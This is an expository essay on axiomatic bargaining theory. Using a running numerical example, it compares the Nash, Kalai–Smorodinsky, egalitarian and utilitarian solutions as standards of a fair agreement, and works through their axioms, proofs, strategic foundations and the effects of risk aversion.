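# Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, Egalitarian and Utilitarian Bargaining Solutions as Standards of a Fair Agreement

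## What a bargaining problem is and what a fair solution is asked to satisfy

In a bargaining problem, two parties can both gain from an agreement, but several agreements are possible and the parties rank them differently. For example, an employer and a trade union both lose from a strike but want different wages. The mathematician John Nash gave the subject its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He treated wage negotiations, trade between two states and a single seller facing a single buyer as cases of one abstract problem, and proposed a formula that picks one agreement in every such case. Economists call such a formula a bargaining solution, or a bargaining rule.

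Four rules have received most of the attention. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky defended in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains, and the utilitarian solution maximises the total gain.

The survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) distinguishes two readings of a bargaining rule. On the positive reading, the rule predicts what rational negotiators will agree to, while on the normative reading it recommends an agreement, as an arbitrator might. Nash leaned towards prediction, though he also wrote of "fair bargains". The mathematics is the same for both readings, but whether a rule is a good standard of fairness is a question about the normative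 one.

### Payoffs and lotteries

A bargaining rule needs numerical utilities, and Nash took his from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives a person's utility scale from their choices between lotteries. The scale assigns 0 to the worst possible outcome and 100 to the best. Any outcome in between has a utility of 100p, where p is the probability at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and entering a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For example, if the best outcome is 100 dollars and the worst is nothing, someone who is indifferent between 25 dollars for certain and a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing has a utility of 50 for the 25 dollars. The scale therefore reflects attitudes to risk, and utility need not be proportional to money.

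The procedure works if the person's preferences are orderly. Among other things, Nash assumed that the person can rank any two prospects, that the ranking is transitive, and that replacing one prospect inside a lottery by an equally good one makes no difference. The utility of a lottery is then the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

u(pX + (1 − p)Y) = p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Y).

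The 0 and the 100 were arbitrary, however. If u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both describe temperature. This matters for fairness because a payoff of 40 for each party does not mean that they gain equally. Saying that they do requires an interpersonal comparison, which measures both parties' gains on a common scale and cannot be derived from their choices between lotteries.

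Suppose that two parties, A and B, can sign any one of four deals, worth (0, 60), (40, 48), (80, 16) and (90, 0), with A's utility listed first. Without a deal, both get 0. The parties can also agree to toss a fair coin between (40, 48) and (80, 16), which gives A an expected utility of 60 and B an expected utility of 32. A weighted coin can give any other point on the straight line between those two deals. Lotteries over the four deals and no deal fill the whole polygon with corners (0, 0), (0, 60), (40, 48), (80, 16) and (90, 0). The set of possible payoffs is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

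### The formal definitions

The feasible set, S, contains every payoff pair that some agreement, or a lottery over agreements, would give. In the example, S is the polygon. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the pair of payoffs the parties get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). Kıbrıs points out that either party can bring about d alone, by refusing to agree, while every other point in S requires the consent of both. A party's gain from an agreement x = (x₁, x₂) is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff, so A gains x₁ − d₁ and B gains x₂ − d₂.

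The Pareto frontier is the part of S where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. In the example, it runs along the outer edge of the polygon from (0, 60) through (40, 48) and (80, 16) to (90, 0). Each extra unit for A reduces B's payoff by 0.3 units on the first stretch, 0.8 on the second and 1.6 on the last. The ideal point gives each party the best payoff it could get while the other is no worse off than without a deal. For A and B it is (90, 60), which lies outside the polygon, so they cannot both get their best payoff.

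A bargaining problem is the pair (S, d). Theorists normally assume that S is convex, closed and bounded, that either party can throw away some of its gain, and that at least one point in S is better than d for both. A bargaining solution F assigns each such problem one point of S, written F(S, d), where F₁ is A's payoff and F₂ is B's.

Under this definition, F must choose the same payoffs for any two negotiations with the same S and the same d, even if one concerns a divorce settlement and the other a fishing quota. If one party worked harder for the surplus or has a prior right to it, that can affect the outcome only through the payoff numbers. This is a substantial assumption, called welfarism. Kıbrıs notes that all the standard rules satisfy it and that critics have objected to it.

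### The axioms

In this literature, an axiom is a property that a rule may or may not have. Defenders of each rule base their argument for it on a short list of axioms.

Pareto efficiency requires the agreement to lie on the frontier. In symbols, no y in S has y₁ ≥ F₁(S, d) and y₂ ≥ F₂(S, d) with at least one inequality strict. The requirement is meant to avoid waste. At (20, 20), for example, A and B would pass up (40, 48), which both prefer. A weaker version rules out an agreement only if another feasible one would make both parties better off. The two versions are equivalent in the running example because its frontier has no horizontal or vertical stretch.

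Individual rationality requires that neither party be worse off than without a deal: F₁(S, d) ≥ d₁ and F₂(S, d) ≥ d₂. A party that would lose by signing can refuse. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes efficiency as a kind of collective rationality and observes that neither requirement implies the other. The pair (20, 20) is individually rational but inefficient. The pair (80, 16) is efficient, but B would have no reason to accept it if B could get 20 without a deal.

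Symmetry requires a solution to give interchangeable parties equal utility. If d₁ = d₂, and S contains (x₂, x₁) whenever it contains (x₁, x₂), then F₁(S, d) = F₂(S, d). The normative reason is impartiality, since nothing in the problem justifies favouring either side. Nash, who was thinking about prediction, used the axiom to represent equal bargaining skill. Symmetry alone does not restrict the solution in the running example, where A can reach 90 and B only 60. It matters there only when combined with axioms that link one problem to another.

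Scale invariance is the axiom that changing the unit or zero point of one party's utility must not change the chosen agreement. If we replace every pair (x₁, x₂), including d, by (a₁x₁ + b₁, a₂x₂ + b₂), where a₁ and a₂ are positive and b₁ and b₂ are any numbers, the solution must change from (F₁, F₂) to (a₁F₁ + b₁, a₂F₂ + b₂). For example, if we double all of B's numbers, so that B's best payoff is 120 instead of 60, the parties should still sign the same deal. The reason for the axiom is that the unit and zero point of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility are arbitrary.

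Whether to accept scale invariance depends on how one interprets the payoffs. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a fundamental split in the theory. One view is that payoffs only encode preferences, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are based on this view. The other is that payoffs measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions require this second view, because equalising or adding gains makes sense only if they share a common unit.

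The axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the choice stay the same when agreements that were not chosen are removed. If S is a subset of T, the disagreement point d is the same for both, and F(T, d) lies in S, then F(S, d) = F(T, d). For example, if a rule picks (60, 32) for A and B, it must still pick (60, 32) after a new law forbids any agreement that gives A more than 70. Nash reasoned that two people who regard an agreement as fair within a large set should be willing to promise not to pursue certain others, which would leave them with a smaller set that still contains the agreement.

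Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers to call the axiom "contraction independence", because its usual name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", prejudges whether the lost alternatives were irrelevant. He recalls that Nash later expressed misgivings about the axiom, and that R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that some contractions skew the remaining agreements towards one party and so seem to call for an adjustment in that party's favour. The imaginary law is an example, since it removes only agreements that A liked and B did not, and B might reasonably ask for more than 32 afterwards.

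Monotonicity axioms require that a party not lose when the possibilities improve. Individual monotonicity, in the form Kıbrıs gives, reflects the idea that A should not lose from having more to bargain over when B's ideal payoff is unchanged. If S is a subset of T, and d and B's ideal payoff are the same in both, then F₁(S, d) ≤ F₁(T, d), and likewise with the parties exchanged. Strong monotonicity drops the condition about ideal payoffs. Whenever S is a subset of T and d is the same, F₁(S, d) ≤ F₁(T, d) and F₂(S, d) ≤ F₂(T, d). A strongly monotonic rule never gives either party a reason to obstruct an expansion of what the two can do together.

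Suppose a fifth deal, worth (100, 0), is added to the example. A's ideal payoff rises from 90 to 100, and B's stays at 60. Individual monotonicity then requires only that A be no worse off than before, while strong monotonicity requires this of both A and B.

### What a characterisation proves

Many rules satisfy each of these axioms on its own, but the main results of the field show that only one rule satisfies certain combinations of them. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, described the method as stating general properties that a solution should have and deducing that only one solution has them. A theorem of this kind is called an axiomatic characterisation. To prove it, the theorist checks that the rule satisfies every axiom, then shows that any other rule satisfying them all must pick the same point as that rule in every problem.

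Nash's axioms were efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the only rule that satisfies all four is the one that maximises the product of gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with individual monotonicity and showed that the new list also singles out a unique solution, which differs from Nash's. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, states that among rules satisfying weak efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies individual monotonicity.

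No rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, independence and individual monotonicity together, so choosing a rule means giving up at least one of them. A rule with all five properties would have to be both the Nash rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which disagree in many problems. The egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity, the most demanding of the monotonicity axioms above, but not scale invariance.

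A characterisation shows that anyone who accepts its axioms must accept the rule, but it does not prove that the axioms are right. A person who finds the rule's choice unfair in some case therefore has a reason to doubt at least one axiom, though the theorem does not identify which one. Kıbrıs stresses that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. Symmetry seems compelling when an arbitrator divides an inheritance between twins, but much less so when one party represents a thousand people and the other represents ten. Without symmetry, Nash's remaining axioms permit a family of weighted rules that favour one side or the other.

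More than one list of axioms can characterize the same rule. Roth proved that Nash's theorem still holds if efficiency is replaced by a strict form of individual rationality, which requires both parties to gain. So even a firm supporter of the Nash solution need not share Nash's reasons for it. Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, accordingly treats the logical and conceptual independence of the axioms as a subject in its own right.

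### Where the choice of rule is invisible

In the most familiar bargaining problem, two parties divide 100 units of a payoff that they can transfer freely, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. The feasible set is the triangle of all pairs with x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 100. Efficiency requires the two shares to sum to 100 and symmetry requires them to be equal, so any rule with both properties must give the same 50–50 split.

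The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, which is 2,500 at 50–50 and 2,400 at 60–40. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects 50–50, because it gives each party half of its ideal payoff of 100, and so does the egalitarian solution, because the gains are equal. The utilitarian solution allows every division that uses up the 100 units, since all of them have the same total. Kıbrıs mentions that such ties can be broken by taking the midpoint of the tied agreements, which is again 50–50. An observer who sees two people split money evenly therefore learns almost nothing about which standard of fairness they hold.

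A change in one side's attitude to risk alone can make the rules disagree, though. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating the tariff it will charge on imports from the European Union while it prepares to join. The tariff t lies between 0 and 1. When the Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all set the tariff at one half. If the country is instead averse to risk, with a payoff of √t, the Nash rule sets the tariff at one third and the other two set it at about 0.38.

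*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for separately trained AI systems that have to bargain with each other. The paper argues that in symmetric problems every impartial standard selects the same outcome, provided the parties can toss a fair coin that both observe. In asymmetric problems, reasonable standards can select different outcomes, but they still exclude many. For example, no impartial standard ranks (1, 11) above (15, 10), because (1, 11) has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for the worse-off party.

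The problem facing A and B is asymmetric in this sense, and the four rules pick four different points on its frontier. All four points lie between (40, 48) and (80, 16), so no rule gives either party its ideal payoff. But A's payoff is 1.8 times as large under the rule that favours A most as under the rule that favours A least.

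## The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains

The Nash solution is the agreement at which A's gain multiplied by B's gain is largest. In symbols, it maximises (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) over all points of S at which neither party is worse off than without a deal. A and B both get 0 without a deal, so for them it maximises A's payoff times B's payoff.

Among the four deals, (40, 48) has the largest product, 1,920, against 1,280 for (80, 16) and 0 for the other two. A lottery between (40, 48) and (80, 16) can do better. The frontier between them is the line y = 0.8(100 − x), where x is A's payoff and y is B's. The product along this line, 0.8x(100 − x), peaks at 2,000 when x = 50 and y = 40. The product is lower on the rest of the frontier, so the Nash solution is (50, 40). The parties can reach it with a lottery that gives a 75 per cent chance of signing (40, 48) and a 25 per cent chance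 of signing (80, 16).

Maximising the product of the gains means finding the point where no small move along the frontier raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. At (50, 40), one more unit for A would raise A's gain by 2 per cent and lower B's by 0.8 units, also 2 per cent. At (40, 48), one more unit for A would raise A's gain by 2.5 per cent and lower B's by only 1.7 per cent, so the product can still grow. These percentages stay the same when we change the units of a party's utility, so the rule needs no interpersonal comparison.

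Nash illustrated this with two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Given the utilities Nash assigned to these goods, the product is largest when Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, but since the two scales are arbitrary, this does not mean Bill got the better deal.

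If Bill and Jack can also pay each other, and the numbers stand for dollars, they do best by giving each good to whoever values it more. This creates a total gain of 18 dollars, and the Nash solution gives each of them a profit of 9 dollars.

### The theorem and its proof

The proof of Nash's theorem, that only the product rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, has two halves.

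The easier half of the proof is checking that the product rule has all four properties. It is efficient, because the product would be larger if both parties could gain more. It is scale invariant, because doubling A's utilities doubles every product and so keeps their order, and a change in A's zero point cancels out of x₁ − d₁. It satisfies independence, because the point with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains it. Symmetry follows from convexity. For example, (70, 30) cannot have the largest product in a symmetric set, because the set also contains (30, 70), and a coin toss between the two would give (50, 50), which raises the product from 2,100 to 2,500.

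The harder half of the proof is to show that no other rule satisfies the four axioms. Let F be any rule that satisfies them. We need to show that F picks (50, 40) for A and B, and that the same reasoning works for every other bargaining problem.

We first change the units by dividing all of A's payoffs by 50 and all of B's by 40, which moves the Nash solution from (50, 40) to (1, 1). The corners at (0, 60), (40, 48), (80, 16) and (90, 0) move to (0, 1.5), (0.8, 1.2), (1.6, 0.4) and (1.8, 0). By scale invariance, F must pick (50, 40) in the old units if it picks (1, 1) in the new ones.

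Next, we enclose the polygon in a larger, symmetric set. At each of its corners the two payoffs add up to 2 or less, so the whole polygon fits inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This works in every problem, because of convexity. Suppose that some feasible point had a sum above 2, and write it as (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b > 0. A lottery that gives this point with a small probability t, and (1, 1) otherwise, has the product

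(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab.

For small enough t, this is greater than 1. But (1, 1) has the largest product of any feasible point, and its product is exactly 1, so no such point can exist. (Nash drew a large square instead of a triangle, which also covers agreements that would leave one party worse off than no deal.)

The triangle is the familiar problem of dividing a freely transferable payoff, where symmetry and efficiency leave only the equal split, here (1, 1).

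The polygon lies inside the triangle, has the same disagreement point and contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires F to also pick (1, 1) from the polygon. In the original units this is (50, 40), which completes the proof.

The strength of this argument is that it starts from a case almost everyone agrees on, the equal division of a symmetric triangle, and extends the answer to every other case. The extension relies mainly on independence, which is also where a critic can object. In the triangle both parties could hope for as much as 2, whereas in the polygon A's best payoff is 1.8 and B's is 1.5. This difference has no effect on Nash's solution, just as the imaginary law that capped A's payoff would have none. For a related reason, a party can lose under Nash's rule when the possibilities improve, which is why Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted a different axiom.

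### Support from strategic bargaining

The theorem does not describe how the parties negotiate. The Nash solution also has support from models that do, in which the parties accept no axioms and pursue their own interests under fixed rules. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) survey these models in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* and quote Nash's view that the two approaches are complementary and that "each helps to justify and clarify the other". Economists now call the search for such models the Nash program.

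Nash introduced the demand game in 1953. Both parties simultaneously name the payoff they want and cannot back down. If the demands are jointly feasible, both parties get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get their disagreement payoffs. In this form, the game does little to narrow down which agreement the parties will reach. If A demands 80 and B demands 16, neither can do better by changing its own demand alone, so (80, 16) is a Nash equilibrium. Every other point on the frontier, including (50, 40), is also a Nash equilibrium for the same reason.

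Nash's remedy was to add a little uncertainty about where the frontier lies. Two demands close to the frontier may then turn out to be incompatible, so a party that asks for more also raises the risk of getting nothing. In the example, an extra 1.25 units for A adds the same risk as an extra unit for B. At (80, 16), these steps would raise A's payoff by less than 2 per cent and B's by more than 6 per cent. The gain cannot exactly offset the added risk for both parties, so one of them will want to change its demand. The two steps raise both payoffs by the same percentage, 2.5, only at (50, 40). As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium that has some chance of ending in agreement approaches the Nash solution.

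The demand game's weak point is that it assumes binding commitments. The economist Thomas Schelling gave many examples of how hard it is to commit to a take-it-or-leave-it position, and Binmore and colleagues share his doubts.

The game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982 requires no such commitments. A makes an offer, which B can accept or refuse. If B refuses, B makes the next offer, and the two continue to alternate with no final round. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of plans that remain best for each party at every stage of the game. In such an equilibrium, a party cannot gain by making a threat that it would not carry out when the time came.

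Suppose δ = 0.9. A should offer B just enough for B to accept instead of waiting a round to make its own offer, and B should treat A in the same way. Let x be A's payoff under A's offer and z be A's payoff under B's offer. B is indifferent between accepting and waiting if 0.8(100 − x) = 0.9 × 0.8(100 − z), and A is indifferent if z = 0.9x. These equations give x = 100/1.9, or about 52.6. A gets 100/(1 + δ) by making the first offer for any δ of at least two thirds, which keeps both offers on the middle stretch of the frontier. Rubinstein proved that games of this kind have only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the parties agree immediately.

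| δ | Agreement if A makes the first offer | Agreement if B makes the first offer | Product of gains in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (58.8, 32.9) | (41.2, 47.1) | 1,938 |
| 0.9 | (52.6, 37.9) | (47.4, 42.1) | 1,994 |
| 0.99 | (50.25, 39.80) | (49.75, 40.20) | just under 2,000 |

The last column shows why the game leads to the Nash solution. Each player's payoff under the other's offer is δ times its payoff under its own offer. The product of the gains is therefore the same for both offers, which lie on either side of the point where the product is largest. As δ approaches 1, the two offers move together and can only meet at that point, (50, 40), and the advantage of making the first offer disappears.

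Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established this limit for two versions of the game. In one, the parties are impatient, and in the other, they do not mind waiting but each refusal carries a risk that negotiations will break down for good. The calculation for A and B is the same in both. A 10 per cent risk of breakdown has the same effect as a δ of 0.9, so A again gets 52.6, and with a 1 per cent risk A gets 50.25. The breakdown version is closer to Nash's own theory because its payoffs are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, while those in the impatience version reflect attitudes to delay.

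An older argument also starts from the risk of breakdown. Suppose A insists on (70, 24) and B insists on (40, 48). A can get 40 for certain by giving in, so holding out for 70 is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 43 per cent. B can get 24 for certain, so holding out for 48 is worthwhile up to a chance of 50 per cent. Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the party less able to tolerate the risk, here A, will make a concession. That party is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains, and John Harsanyi used Zeuthen's principle to derive the Nash solution. Rasmusen gives a similar intuition for a different model, that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

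It is impressive that such different routes lead to the same point, but the result depends on the details. The survey by Binmore and colleagues includes several exceptions. If delay costs each party a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction of its payoff, the party with the lower cost gets the entire surplus when it makes the first offer. If two people can divide a dollar only into whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium.

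Economists have also found games that lead to rival rules. In 1984 Hervé Moulin designed a game in which the parties first bid for the right to make the opening proposal, and it yields the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Binmore and colleagues question whether such an auction is bargaining in the ordinary sense. That seems a fair reply, but it means that the strategic case for the Nash solution depends on how closely alternating offers resemble real haggling, since the existence of a suitable game alone would also support the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

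### Bargaining weights

The parties in the table are equally patient. When one is more patient than the other, the game leads to a weighted version of Nash's rule, which maximises

(x₁ − d₁)^α · (x₂ − d₂)^β.

The positive numbers α and β are the parties' bargaining weights, and equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, each weight becomes inversely proportional to that party's discount rate, the rate at which a payoff loses value with delay. For example, if B's discount rate is twice A's, then A's weight is twice B's, and the agreement moves from (50, 40) to about (66.7, 26.7). If the parties are impatient and also face a risk of breakdown, the weights approach equality as that risk becomes large relative to their discount rates.

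The weighted rule is popular in applied work. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, notes that economists commonly assume the Nash solution or a generalisation of it when they study wage negotiations between firms and unions, prices between suppliers and customers, and contracts between hospitals and insurers. In these settings the weights can represent differences in bargaining power.

The weights also make the rule very flexible. Weights of 4 to 1 in A's favour produce (80, 16), and weights of 2 to 3 produce (40, 48). Every point on the frontier at which both parties gain is the weighted Nash solution for some pair of weights. Without independent evidence about patience or risk, an economist can therefore fit the weighted rule to any such agreement. The rule is also incomplete as a standard of fairness, because someone still has to decide what weights the parties deserve. Nash's symmetry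 axiom makes the weights equal, and an arbitrator would need a reason to give one party more weight.

### The effect of risk aversion

In the tariff example, the country did worse under Nash's rule once it became averse to risk. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this happens in general when the parties bargain over outcomes that involve no risk. If a more risk-averse person takes one party's place, the other party does better. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorem and note that it also applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

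Suppose that two people divide 100 dollars. One is risk neutral, with a utility equal to the number of dollars received, and the other is risk averse, with a utility equal to the square root of that number. Starting from an even split, moving one dollar to the risk-neutral person raises that person's utility by 2 per cent and lowers the other's by only about 1 per cent. Moving money in this direction therefore increases the product of the gains until the risk-neutral person has 66.7 dollars and the other has 33.3.

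Many people would find this split unfair. Someone without savings may be cautious because a failed negotiation would leave them unable to pay the rent, so Nash's rule gives them less money even though they need it more.

A defender of the rule can reply that the split reflects the parties' true bargaining positions, since a person who fears a breakdown will settle for less. They can also argue that an even split of the money may not be an even split of what matters to the parties. The risk-averse person is indifferent between 50 dollars for certain and a 71 per cent chance of all 100, while for the risk-neutral person the equivalent is a 50 per cent chance. By this measure, the even split favours the cautious party, and Nash's division narrows the gap, with 58 per cent for the cautious party and 67 per cent for the other. Whether this second argument succeeds depends on whether fairness concerns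 preferences over lotteries, as the scale invariance of Nash's solution requires, or something more concrete, such as need.

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion need not be a disadvantage under the Nash solution if the agreements themselves are risky. Suppose two partners are considering a venture that might bankrupt one of them. That partner could end up worse off than with no deal, so the more risk-averse they are, the better the terms they will need before they sign.

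Rausser and Simon found that, under Nash's rule, risk aversion weakens a bargainer only when it applies to gambles that could end in a breakdown or some other bad outcome. A party can be more cautious than another about all other gambles and still be the tougher negotiator against every opponent.

A deeper problem is that attitudes to risk affect the division of the 100 dollars even though the division involves no risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, trace this to expected utility theory, in which the same curve describes both a person's aversion to risk and the declining value of each extra dollar. They applied Nash's rule to Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, which separates the two. When both parties were risk-averse, changes in their risk aversion had no effect on the division. When both liked risk, a party who came to like it more got a smaller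 share, which is the reverse of the usual result. The impatience and breakdown versions of the alternating-offers game, which are equivalent under expected utility, also gave different answers under Yaari's theory, and only the impatience version matched Nash's rule.

Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, also questioned the usual reading of the rule and extended it to a family of preferences outside expected utility. So the claim that Nash's rule penalises cautious people depends on both the rule and a particular theory of how people evaluate risk.

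### Whether a predicted agreement is a fair one

The strategic models give a reason to expect (50, 40) when two equally patient parties bargain freely. This is of some use to an arbitrator, because if A and B can foresee where a negotiation would end, they may accept the same result from an arbitrator and avoid the haggling. A recommendation far from (50, 40) would give one of them a reason to reject arbitration and bargain instead.

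It does not follow that (50, 40) is fair. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is, or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. If B is in a hurry because B's child needs an operation, the alternating-offers game gives A a larger weight and predicts that A will get more. That prediction may well be correct, but few people would say that the operation gives A a better claim to the surplus.

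One could require the parties to be equally patient and equally exposed to the risk of breakdown, so that neither can exploit the other's urgency. The game then leads to the symmetric Nash solution. But the reason for requiring equality would be that such advantages are unfair, and the game provides no argument for that. It only shows what two parties would agree to without those advantages.

Another objection applies to any use of Nash's rule in arbitration. Peitler considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule recommends a coin toss. But for an arbitrator who satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the value of a coin toss is the average of the values of its two outcomes, so it can never be better than both. The same problem arises for A and B. The Nash solution of (50, 40) is a lottery between (40, 48) and (80, 16), and the rule ranks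 the lottery above both deals. Nash's rule thus assumes that each party satisfies these axioms, but recommends choices that no arbitrator who satisfies them would strictly prefer.

One objection is that a lottery gives both people a fair chance, which neither result does on its own. Peitler answers that people may value a public coin toss as a procedure, but that this value then belongs in their payoffs from the start. He asks whether a secret toss by the arbitrator would still seem better than simply choosing one of the two results. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in more than 94.5 per cent of cases.

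Peitler's argument is strongest if the arbitrator is seen as a single decision-maker with a view about which outcome is best. It is weaker if the arbitrator's task is to find terms that two people could both accept in advance, since A and B each evaluate the lottery before they know its result. On that view, the case for (50, 40) rests mainly on Nash's axioms. The most disputed of these is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which implies that what each party should get does not depend on the best payoff it could have hoped for.

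## The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same share of its best possible gain

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected that a party can lose under Nash's rule when its opportunities improve. The blog post *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015) sets out their example, which compares two bargaining problems. In both, each party gets 0 without a deal and at most 1 with one. The first problem's frontier runs from (0, 1) through (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). This problem is symmetric, and Nash's rule picks (0.75, 0.75).

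In the second problem, (1, 0.7) replaces the middle corner. The new feasible set contains the old one, and for any positive payoff to the first party, the second party's maximum is higher. For example, if the first party gets 0.9, the most the second party can get rises from 0.3 to 0.73. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so the second party's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

This happens because the second party can now help the first while giving up little. Moving from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7) raises the first party's gain by a third and lowers the second party's by less than 7 per cent, so the product of their gains grows. Kalai and Smorodinsky thought the second party had good reason to demand more in the second problem than in the first. Their rule gives each party 0.75 in the first problem and about 0.77 in the second.

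### The rule and its theorem

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from the ideal point, which combines the two parties' best possible payoffs. Write this point as m = (m₁, m₂). The solution is the point x on the frontier at which

(x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

Each side of the equation is a party's actual gain divided by its maximum possible gain. On a graph, the solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point.

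For A and B, the ideal point is (90, 60), so B's payoff must be two thirds of A's. On the middle stretch of the frontier, where B gets 0.8(100 − x) if A gets x, this happens at about (54.5, 36.4). Each party then gets 61 per cent of its best payoff. The Nash solution of (50, 40) gives A 56 per cent and B 67 per cent, so B prefers it to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and A does not. Doubling all of B's utilities would double both B's gain and B's maximum gain and leave the percentages unchanged, so this rule, like Nash's, requires no interpersonal comparison.

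The rule was proposed before Kalai and Smorodinsky proved their theorem about it. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, traces it to Howard Raiffa, who proposed it in 1953 as a way for an impartial arbitrator to settle disputes. H. W. Crott proposed the same rule in 1971 on the basis of experimental results.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that for two parties it is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity.

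The rule satisfies individual monotonicity, which means that if the possibilities expand and B's ideal payoff stays the same, A does not get less than before. If A did get less, it would be getting a smaller fraction of its ideal payoff, which cannot have fallen. B would get the same smaller fraction of an unchanged ideal payoff, so B would get less too. But the old agreement would still be available and better for both, which contradicts efficiency.

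To show that no other rule satisfies the four axioms, let F be any rule that does. We divide A's payoffs by 90 and B's by 60, which moves the ideal point to (1, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky point from (54.5, 36.4) to (0.61, 0.61). The outer corners of the polygon move to (0, 1), (0.44, 0.80), (0.89, 0.27) and (1, 0). By scale invariance, if F picks (0.61, 0.61) in the new units, it picks (54.5, 36.4) in the old ones.

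Next, we draw a smaller polygon inside the first, with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.61, 0.61) and (1, 0). It fits because the original polygon is convex and contains all four points. The smaller polygon is symmetric, so F must equal (0.61, 0.61) on it by symmetry and efficiency.

Finally, we restore the agreements we left out. The ideal point stays at (1, 1), so by individual monotonicity neither party can get less than 0.61. Since (0.61, 0.61) is on the frontier of the full polygon, neither can get more without pushing the other below 0.61. F's outcome must therefore be (0.61, 0.61), and the same steps work for any other two-party problem.

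The Kalai–Smorodinsky proof starts with a symmetric set smaller than the actual problem and adds agreements, whereas Nash's proof starts with a larger one and removes them. Roth points out that the Kalai–Smorodinsky proof needs monotonicity only when both ideal payoffs stay the same, a weaker condition he calls restricted monotonicity. A critic of the theorem must therefore reject even this condition or one of the three axioms that Nash also accepted.

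### Whether unreachable hopes matter

Nash's defenders can reply with their own example. Suppose a new law forbids any agreement that gives A more than 60. Both Nash's choice, (50, 40), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice, (54.5, 36.4), remain legal. Nash's rule still selects (50, 40). But the ideal point is now (60, 60), so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule requires equal payoffs and selects (44.4, 44.4). A loses about 10 units under that rule, even though the law banned only agreements that neither rule had chosen.

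Adding an agreement can have a similar effect. In the earlier case, which has a fifth deal worth (100, 0) instead of the law, A's ideal payoff rises to 100.

| Problem | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Original four deals | (50, 40) | (54.5, 36.4) |
| A's payoff capped at 60 | (50, 40) | (44.4, 44.4) |
| Fifth deal, (100, 0), added | (50, 40) | (57.1, 34.3) |

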